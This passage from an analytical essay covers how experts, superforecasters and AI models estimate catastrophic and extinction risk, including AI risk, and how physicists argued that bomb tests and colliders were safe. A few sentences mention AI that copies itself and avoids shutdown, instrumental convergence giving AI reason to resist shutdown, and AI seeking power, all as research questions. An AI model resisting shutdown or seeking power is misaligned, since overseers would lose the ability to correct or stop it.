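| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

Hadshar explains in an overview written with the institute that a catastrophe here meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Even on nuclear war, the experts' 0.55% chance of extinction was over seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The superforecasters thought engineered pathogens were less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, at 0.01%, whereas Ord's table rates engineered pandemics as about 30 times more dangerous than nuclear war.

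Four months of argument changed few participants' minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, it notes that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. But the same tendency can also keep sceptics from changing their minds.

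Some participants gave more mundane explanations. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time the details were forgotten. Others disliked arguing in written threads where most people were anonymous. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The tournament shows that this format failed to produce agreement, but it doesn't show that argument in general would fail.

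People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for biology and nuclear weapons. This suggests that the estimates partly reflect a general outlook, such as how well someone expects governments to cope with danger, because a purely technical disagreement about AI would not affect the other estimates.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had performed about equally well overall. Both had underestimated AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

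| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes weren't independent, because rapid progress in language models contributed to all four. The experts' fair advantage is therefore much closer to that from a single question than to the figure of about 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying the four results. It also concerns only how fast AI improves, which is one step on the way to a catastrophe.

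Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The experts had expected 600,000 tonnes and the superforecasters 320,000.

Individual forecasters easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. This is a serious problem when the subject is catastrophe, because a rule that always predicts "no catastrophe" will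 have a perfect record until one occurs.

The institute also measured the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, and all were close to zero. Readers therefore can't use these scores to choose between the experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1%, or to dismiss either group as bad forecasters. Forecasting skill may still help in judging extinction risk. With only 38 questions, luck explains much of the differences between people's scores, which would hide a modest correlation. Most of the questions also had little to do with how a catastrophe would unfold. More questions will resolve in 2030, when the institute can test whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about the rest of the century.

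Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that 421 forecasters, mostly early in their careers, predicted AI's test scores better than its consequences. Their median forecasts were almost exact on two AI benchmarks and fairly close on two others. But they expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

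### Forecasts from experts and AI models in 2026

The tournament's figures for AI predate ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer ones from the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The panel includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The main question was how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills, within five years, "more than 10% of the people alive at the start".

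Forecasters also answered assuming slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

In September the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models make the forecasts. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) says that every week each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. AIRO defines a catastrophe as "an event that kills at least 10% of the global population", and for an AI catastrophe, AI must be "the proximate cause". The table combines the experts' medians with the first AIRO forecasts, made on September 10, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

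| Catastrophe and forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe, experts assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe, experts assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI catastrophe, AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Any catastrophe, experts | — | 4.2% | 10% |
| Any catastrophe, AIRO | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

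If progress is rapid, the experts' risk estimates are five times as high over the longer periods and more than twelve times as high up to 2030. Forecasters explained that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before any event killed a tenth of humanity.

The difference between the scenarios doesn't directly measure the benefit of slowing AI down. As Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, conditional forecasts can reflect correlation as well as causation. If forecasters think the Democrats will probably win only if the economy is already bad, they will predict a bad economy after a Democratic win without believing that the win causes it. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress might also have weaker regulation or a fiercer race between companies, and some of the extra risk could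 come from those.

It is also unclear how likely the experts consider each scenario. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked them what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for reality, then presented their answers as probabilities. The institute corrected the report after readers objected, as its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records. The average expert thought 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", which is not the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

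In the models' AIRO forecasts, the chance of an AI catastrophe within 12 months is 0.01%. The later figures imply a yearly risk of about 0.29% between 2031 and 2050, and 0.14% in the second half of the century. The experts' medians also imply a lower yearly risk after 2050. This resembles a time of perils, but the risk only halves, and that hypothesis requires a far larger fall.

### Why accuracy on short questions is not enough

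The case for listening to AIRO is that AI models now forecast very well. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time.

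Newer evidence supports parity between AI and human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the same questions. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with about 20 points a year earlier. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026), who a year earlier had doubted that AI could compete, now considers it close to human performance.

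We can't learn much from any of this about a catastrophe in 2050. Questions on these benchmarks resolve soon, and many come with data or a market price. One question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, and a forecaster can consult temperature records to answer it. Good Judgment notes that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. There is no comparable data on extinction, and a model would mainly have other people's guesses to copy. AIRO's four models may find the same guesses online. They probably share some errors too, since two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

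Small probabilities are also very hard to test. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030, another gives 0.1%, and a reader trusts them equally. If no catastrophe occurs by then, the reader's confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to 49.8%. Good scores on everyday questions won't settle which forecaster to trust either, because those questions mostly test whether a forecaster can tell 30% from 60%, not 0.1% from 1%.

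AI progress has been unusually hard to forecast. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts Alexander consulted still thought the models were worse than top superforecasters. Forecasting what AI would do under a new policy requires both predicting AI progress and answering conditional questions.

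### How little near-term evidence would settle

The tournament left open whether more time and better discussion would bring people's views closer together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes an eight-week attempt in 2023 to narrow the disagreement between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project, while concerned participants spent 31. In the project, "existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or almost no economy.

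The median concerned participant initially put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Even the concerned group's small drop was partly due to outside events, as three of the six members who lowered their estimates cited the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4.

The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with sceptics giving this a 90% chance and concerned participants 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics started from the observation that the world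 usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

The participants then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants' own figures implied that the answer would shrink a typical gap by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

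An example from the study shows why a very informative question may do so little. A concerned forecaster who starts at 25% sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%; if not, it rises to 29.7%. The average is still

$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

Someone who expects new evidence to lower their estimate should lower it now. A sceptic at 1% sees a 20% chance of a worrying event that would raise their estimate to 3.4%. If that event and the one that would reassure a concerned participant both happened, the two would nearly agree. But each considers their own event unlikely, and what would move one person might not move the other. Concerned participants would mostly be swayed by progress in making AI do what people intend, and sceptics by lethal technologies or AI actually seeking power.

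The groups did not consider the near-term economic effects of AI, or progress in many of its abilities, to be strong tests. A few more years of impressive AI are therefore unlikely to settle the argument. Research designed around the disputed steps could do more to settle it, but funders will have to make much of the decision before the groups agree.

### The dispute over personal estimates

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at ">10% within the next decade" in a social media post. Many people in AI call such a figure their "P(doom)". Hubinger's spread widely and annoyed people who thought it looked like the result of a calculation.

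The data journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". We can estimate the chance of dying in a plane crash from a century of aviation records, but nobody has such data on extinction. Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that forecasters of AI extinction have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models", so their hunches deserve no more trust than anyone else's. An expert's reputation then takes the place of the missing evidence. Shendruk also raises the common objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

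In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) asks what such numbers are for. Some predictions are small talk, others win attention for the forecaster, and even an accurate one may not help. A maker of mainframe computers once carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but gave too little thought to whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that correctly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% would still not know what the danger would look like or how to prevent it.

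These critics are right that Hubinger's number is a credence, not a measurement. Others cannot check the reasoning behind it unless Hubinger supplies it. But Shendruk goes too far in calling the number meaningless and claiming that combining many people's numbers cannot make them more reliable. Combining forecasts clearly improved accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions. We don't know whether it helps with extinction, since averaging does not remove an error that everybody shares.

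Small changes in wording also matter. Shendruk's article at one point gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030. At a constant yearly rate, a 10% risk over a decade is equivalent to only about 4.4% by the end of 2030. That is still about 15 times the panel experts' median for the same date, and the experts' figure covers any AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

The usual reply to the critics is that a decision implies a probability anyway. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* if the catastrophe were otherwise going to happen. On expected value, it is worth buying when the probability *p* of the catastrophe satisfies

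$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If the precaution costs $10 billion and the loss is $10 trillion, the threshold is 0.1%. A government that refuses to pay because it thinks the risk too small is acting as though *p* were below 0.1%, even if it never estimates *p*.

So a government can't avoid the question by declining to estimate. It doesn't need a precise figure, though, because the decision depends only on whether the probability is above the threshold. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and a concerned forecaster who puts it at 20% should both buy this precaution. One sceptic in the 2023 study similarly said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. But if the precaution cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 10%, and only the concerned forecaster should buy it. A government may also refuse a precaution for other reasons, such as its effect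 on civil liberties, so the decision does not always reveal what the government believes about the risk.

### How to use a forecast

**The experts who answer may not be typical.** In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement unusually concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risk may differ from their colleagues in other ways too. Surveys can reach more typical researchers but have other problems, such as low response rates. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in AI and got 111 replies. The respondents fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other viewing it as an uncontrollable agent. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental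 convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to resist shutdown. The least worried respondents knew least about AI safety, perhaps because learning about the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people read more about them. The most worried were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning.

Estimates of catastrophic risk depend on how catastrophe is defined. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports a study of 272 experts whose estimates look much more alarming than the panel's. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, and the highest was 21.5%. The panel's experts gave 0.3% by 2030. But Noetel's study counted either a loss of more than $100 billion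 or a million deaths as a catastrophe. When the panel was asked about AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, its experts gave a 62% chance by 2050.

The format of the answer can matter even more. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, people who estimated the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in a million", gave figures about a million times lower than those from people who used percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters. Even a much smaller effect could change a median from 1% to 0.01%, so anyone commissioning a forecast should ask some participants for odds and others for percentages.

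**A median doesn't show how widely forecasts vary.** In nearly every group in the tournament, individual estimates of extinction from AI ran from 0% to about 75%. The institute's confidence intervals were far narrower because they describe uncertainty about the group's median, not about whether humanity will survive. AIRO's forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. A funder can repeat a calculation with the lowest and highest credible figures. If the project is worth funding in both cases, the funder doesn't need to settle which forecaster is right.

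A forecast is especially useful when it shows what would change it. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. A funder can watch for that test result and spend more on protection when it arrives. AIRO gives a similar forecast for general AI ability. If progress over six months is at the upper end of the models' forecasts, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.7%. Forecasts that change weekly also need a date when they are quoted. Harford gives AIRO's estimate for 2050 as under 5%, though it was 6% at the launch.

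## Allowing for errors in a safety calculation

Forecasters usually give the chance of a catastrophe as a percentage. Physicists who assess a particular experiment often arrive at far smaller numbers, such as one in a billion, and support them with pages of equations. The chance of a serious mistake somewhere in those pages is much higher than one in a billion, even though the result looks more trustworthy than a forecaster's estimate.

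Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the consequences. Experts who calculate the probability of a disaster are really giving its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster, *A* means that the argument is sound and ¬*A* means that it is not, the probability a decision-maker needs is

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X\mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid \neg A)$$

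The experts supply only *P*(*X*|*A*), the chance of disaster if they are right. Suppose they put it at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues then assume a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster:

$$10^{-9}\times 0.999 + 10^{-3}\times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001\times 10^{-6}$$

The risk is now just over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. The table uses the same two assumptions for other starting figures.

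| Experts' figure | After allowing for argument error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |

Once the experts' estimate of a disaster's probability is far below one in a million, lowering it further achieves nothing. Calling the disaster impossible doesn't help either, because they can only mean that it is impossible if their present beliefs are correct.

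The correction raises the estimate whenever the experts' figure is below *P*(*X*|¬*A*). Some people object that a mistake could just as easily have made the experts' figure too high. They are right about ordinary risks, and the 10% in the table falls slightly, but a figure of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion.

Another objection is that the doubt never goes away, since any new argument could also be wrong, but additional arguments can reduce it. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, both fail only once in a million cases. If the chance of disaster when both fail is still one in a thousand, the risk due to error drops from one in a million with one argument to one in a billion with two. The reduction is smaller if the arguments aren't independent. For example, if the failure of one gives the other a 10% chance of failing too,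 the risk due to error is one in ten million, a hundred times higher than with independent arguments.

Ord and colleagues argue that their method does not forbid acts like dropping a pencil, even though nobody can strictly prove them safe. Without any plausible mechanism for disaster, keeping hold of the pencil is just as likely to end the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel. This helps distinguish their method from Pascal's mugging. They also apply the method to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the experts' estimate of one in a billion at face value, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

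The weakest part of the method is *P*(*X*|¬*A*), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. A flawed argument for safety doesn't make anything dangerous, just as a faulty proof that tea is harmless gives us no reason to think tea is harmful. A reviewer should therefore start from how plausible the disaster looked before the experts began, and then ask whether the flaw would make it more plausible.

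### Theory, model and calculation

An argument is sound only if the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculation is correct. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers take a theory of gravity, build a model of the bodies that matter and their positions, and calculate the path. If *T*, *M* and *C* stand for success at each stage, and mistakes in arithmetic are unrelated to the other two, then

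$$P(A) = P(T)\times P(M\mid T)\times P(C)$$

With chances of 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the argument has a 1.2% chance of being flawed, most of it from the model.

Theories can fail because of something nobody suspects. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat to estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Physicists had not yet discovered radioactivity, which also heats the planet. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Smaller errors can also persist. For more than 30 years, biologists believed that humans had 48 chromosomes instead of 46.

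The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 relied on a bad model. The designers at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, were expert physicists who knew the experiment was dangerous. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics but had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

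Calculation errors are the easiest to count. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a wrong dose can kill. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest an error rate of about one in a thousand per simple calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

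Retractions give a rough guide to how often whole papers are seriously flawed. Biomedical journals retract only about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical model estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. None of these rates comes from safety reports on physics experiments. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, and a rounding error seldom overturns a conclusion, but many seriously flawed papers are never retracted. One in a thousand is a reasonable starting estimate for the chance of a serious error in a careful report, and the estimate should be higher if the report relies on a long chain of reasoning.

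### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse, and if they released enough, the reaction might spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to go to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later led the laboratory's theoretical work, analyzed the problem and found the reaction extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski then did a much more detailed calculation. Bethe described the episode in a 1991 interview, which Horgan publishes in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

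Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a version of the calculation in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. They deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react nearly every time they touch. The losses were still larger at every temperature, but the margin narrowed as the air got hotter, and at about 100 billion degrees it was less than a factor of three.

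No bomb could have come close to producing those conditions. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken over a thousand tonnes of nuclear fuel, and the first bomb tested contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a larger fireball, the electrons would also lose more energy to light, which would stop the reaction.

Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler argument. A bomb heats the surrounding air to roughly a million degrees, whereas the centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees. Even there, the reaction between hydrogen and carbon takes millions of years, which is too slow for an explosion by a factor of around 10¹⁴. Stars also do not explode, although they contain the elements found in air and water. The argument is a partly independent check, though Bethe admitted that astronomers' knowledge of temperatures inside stars also rested on theory.

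The famous probability came later, in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview in which Compton claimed to have set a limit of three in a million for the chance of destroying the world. The calculations had supposedly come out slightly below this limit. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million. Konopinski and his colleagues did not calculate a probability, and Kent finds nothing in their work from which anyone could derive one. Bethe maintained that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. When Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and called it far too large.

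Kent suspects that Compton did say it, since Compton never corrected Buck. If so, the man who oversaw much of the project thought a three-in-a-million risk was about acceptable. With around 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

Bethe's confidence was well founded, since the calculation relied on well-tested physics and its assumptions overstated the danger. But Konopinski and his colleagues conceded at the end that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and that their argument was complex enough to make further work desirable. Time reported that Bethe told a Senate committee ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", a weaker claim than the "no chance whatever" of later years. Castle Bravo is a reason to prefer the more cautious wording.

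### Strangelets at Brookhaven

The theoretical case against a disaster at Brookhaven's collider was fairly strong. A strangelet has a negative charge only if more than a third of its quarks are strange. Strange quarks are heavier than the ordinary kinds, so a strangelet should contain fewer of them and have a positive charge. It would then repel the nuclei around it and stop growing. Physicists also thought that such violent collisions were unlikely to produce strangelets of any kind. The laboratory's panel found these arguments sufficient but could not derive a probability from them.

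The panel based its risk estimate on the Moon, which has survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays, fast particles from space. In the first version of its report, the most cautious assumptions gave a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, which the panel thought left "a comfortable margin of error". After criticism from Kent, the panel lowered the limit to 1 in 100,000 and withdrew the reassuring words.

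Kent has a guess about how the confusion arose. Let *p* be the chance that the collider makes a dangerous strangelet. On the original cautious assumptions, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000*p* of them on the Moon, so

$$P(\text{Moon survives}) = e^{-10{,}000p}$$

The Moon's survival rules out a large risk of disaster at the collider, but it is very weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. If disaster were nearly certain, the Moon's chance of surviving would be about *e*<sup>−10,000</sup>. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, its chance of surviving is 37%.

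Collisions on the Moon also don't fully match those planned for the collider. The collider was to smash gold nuclei together, but collisions between nuclei that heavy are too rare on the Moon to give a useful limit. The panel had to assume that iron, with less than a third as many particles in its nucleus, behaves in much the same way. A strangelet made on the Moon would also be moving fast and might break up before it came to rest, whereas head-on collisions in a machine could leave one almost still.

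A group of physicists at CERN avoided the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in space. If these collisions made strangelets, some would drift until they became part of new stars, which would then explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. From this, the group calculated an upper limit on the risk of 2 in 100 million over ten years, or 2 in a billion a year.

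*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) looked for gaps in this argument. If strangelets last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, those made in a laboratory could still destroy the Earth, while nearly all of those made in space would decay before they reached a star. Nobody had evidence that strangelets behave this way. But when the planet is at stake, scientists can't ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, though they could in ordinary research.

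The argument from exploding stars has about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, which is over a hundred thousand times the group's limit on the total risk. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that earlier arguments had ignored survivor bias, and their corrected limit was one in a trillion a year. If Thomas is right that survivors can take their record at face value, the omission mattered much less.

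The papers also contain simpler mistakes. The CERN group concluded that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but its upper limit on the risk, 2 in a billion a year, allows a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time.

This shows that the exact limits deserved little trust and that the case for safety depended mainly on the theory, but it does not make the disaster likely. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* reports that by 2016 Brookhaven had extended the programme past its original ten years, greatly increased the number of collisions and added copper and uranium, all without a new safety assessment. Staff pointed out that nothing had gone wrong, but this is only partly reassuring because a strangelet might take many years to grow.

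### How small is small enough?

Even if the panel's limits were correct, the weakest of them, 1 in 100,000, would allow up to 60,000 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive. Kent guesses that most people would let the experiment go ahead only if it were certain to kill fewer than about ten.

For a firmer standard, Kent turned to British policy on radioactive waste. Operators had to keep reducing the yearly risk of serious harm until it fell below one in a million, for accidents that would typically kill about five people. To allow no more expected deaths from the end of the world, the yearly risk would have to be below

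$$10^{-6}\times\frac{5}{6\times 10^{9}} \approx 10^{-15}$$

The CERN group's limit is about two million times higher. Including future generations, Kent estimates a loss of 10¹⁷ lives over the next billion years, which lowers the acceptable risk to about 10⁻²² a year.

Some physicists and officials pointed to the value of the research, which this standard leaves out. Kent accepted that a discovery might have a small chance of saving many lives, but answered that this would justify taking a risk, whereas the laboratories had claimed there was no risk worth mentioning. Others feared that such a strict limit would stop physics and much else. Kent wanted to see examples before giving up the limit.

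People involved in policy at both laboratories also discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent objects that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by saying that everyone dies of something. Even if the test is accepted, the CERN group's limit of 2 in a billion narrowly fails it, and the panel's weakest limit fails it by a factor of a thousand.

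Kent is right that the limits from the Moon and the stars were not enough by themselves. The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ is harder to defend as a rule. Regulators are less strict when they expect large benefits. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, the American nuclear regulator has considered an added cancer risk of 1.3 in 10,000 from power-plant accidents acceptable. It is also doubtful that any calculation could show a risk to be that small. If an argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below one in a trillion to meet that limit.

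### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2008. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the argument for its safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions. A 2003 CERN report argued that such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it, and CERN commissioned another study.

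The resulting paper, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, appeared in 2008. They gave three arguments, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed:

- Several different theories predict that tiny black holes evaporate quickly.
- If they don't evaporate, they should also be unable to shed their electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then have come to rest inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth is still here.
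- If they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, those made by cosmic rays could fly straight through the Earth, while slower ones from the collider might stay. In some versions of the theory, a black hole would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it. In the others, white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones, would have died much younger than the stars astronomers observe.

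The third argument matters because some of the dangerous versions would destroy the Earth fairly quickly. Johnson reports that with one extra dimension, the Earth might last only 300,000 years.

Ord and colleagues considered the combined arguments much stronger than any single one, but still thought they should not settle the matter. Suppose society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster must then be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no argument for a figure that low.

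A disaster would require extra dimensions, black holes that do not evaporate, and a mistake about dense stars. Each seems unlikely, but less so if physicists have misunderstood gravity, which is the case in question. A figure below 0.15% seems defensible to me only if somebody has set out the judgement behind it and others have challenged it, and nobody had done this in 2008.

Mangano did mention a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk that year. Johnson explains that this was the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. Such a low figure is strong evidence of safety if the astrophysics is right, but it isn't the chance that the LHC will destroy the Earth.

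CERN's chief scientist, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* that officials had been instructed to say the risk was zero rather than very small. Quantum mechanics gives even a pen a tiny chance of falling through a table, and Engelen worried about how the public would take such remarks. This is a fair concern, since people easily mistake an upper limit for an estimate. But as Johnson replies, the critics had described a specific way the LHC could cause harm, so their concern was not like the pen example.

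### A reviewer's checklist

A safety case is stronger when it rests on several independent arguments that no single mistake would defeat. Checking the same argument repeatedly helps less. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units burst during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, which four engineering reviews had also missed. At Brookhaven, the theoretical case for safety and the limits from astronomy were not fully independent, because both relied partly on the same assumptions about strange matter.

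Having an outsider repeat the arithmetic can catch errors. Kent originally gave the panel's weakest limit as 2 in 100,000, or about 120,000 expected deaths. This was double the correct figure, and it stayed in the published paper for 11 years, until Johnson tried to derive it and could not.

Reviewers should have nothing to gain if the experiment goes ahead. The American judge Richard Posner noted that every member of the Brookhaven panel either planned to work on the collider or wanted its results. All five members of the LHC's safety group came from CERN's own theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later called the outcome of such reviews "a foregone conclusion", though he accepted that CERN had a duty to demonstrate its safety arguments. Completely disinterested experts may be hard to find, since about half the world's particle physicists do research at CERN. A laboratory can instead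 pay a separate team to attack the safety case, which Kent and Ord et al. both recommend. The two sides can then answer each other over several rounds.

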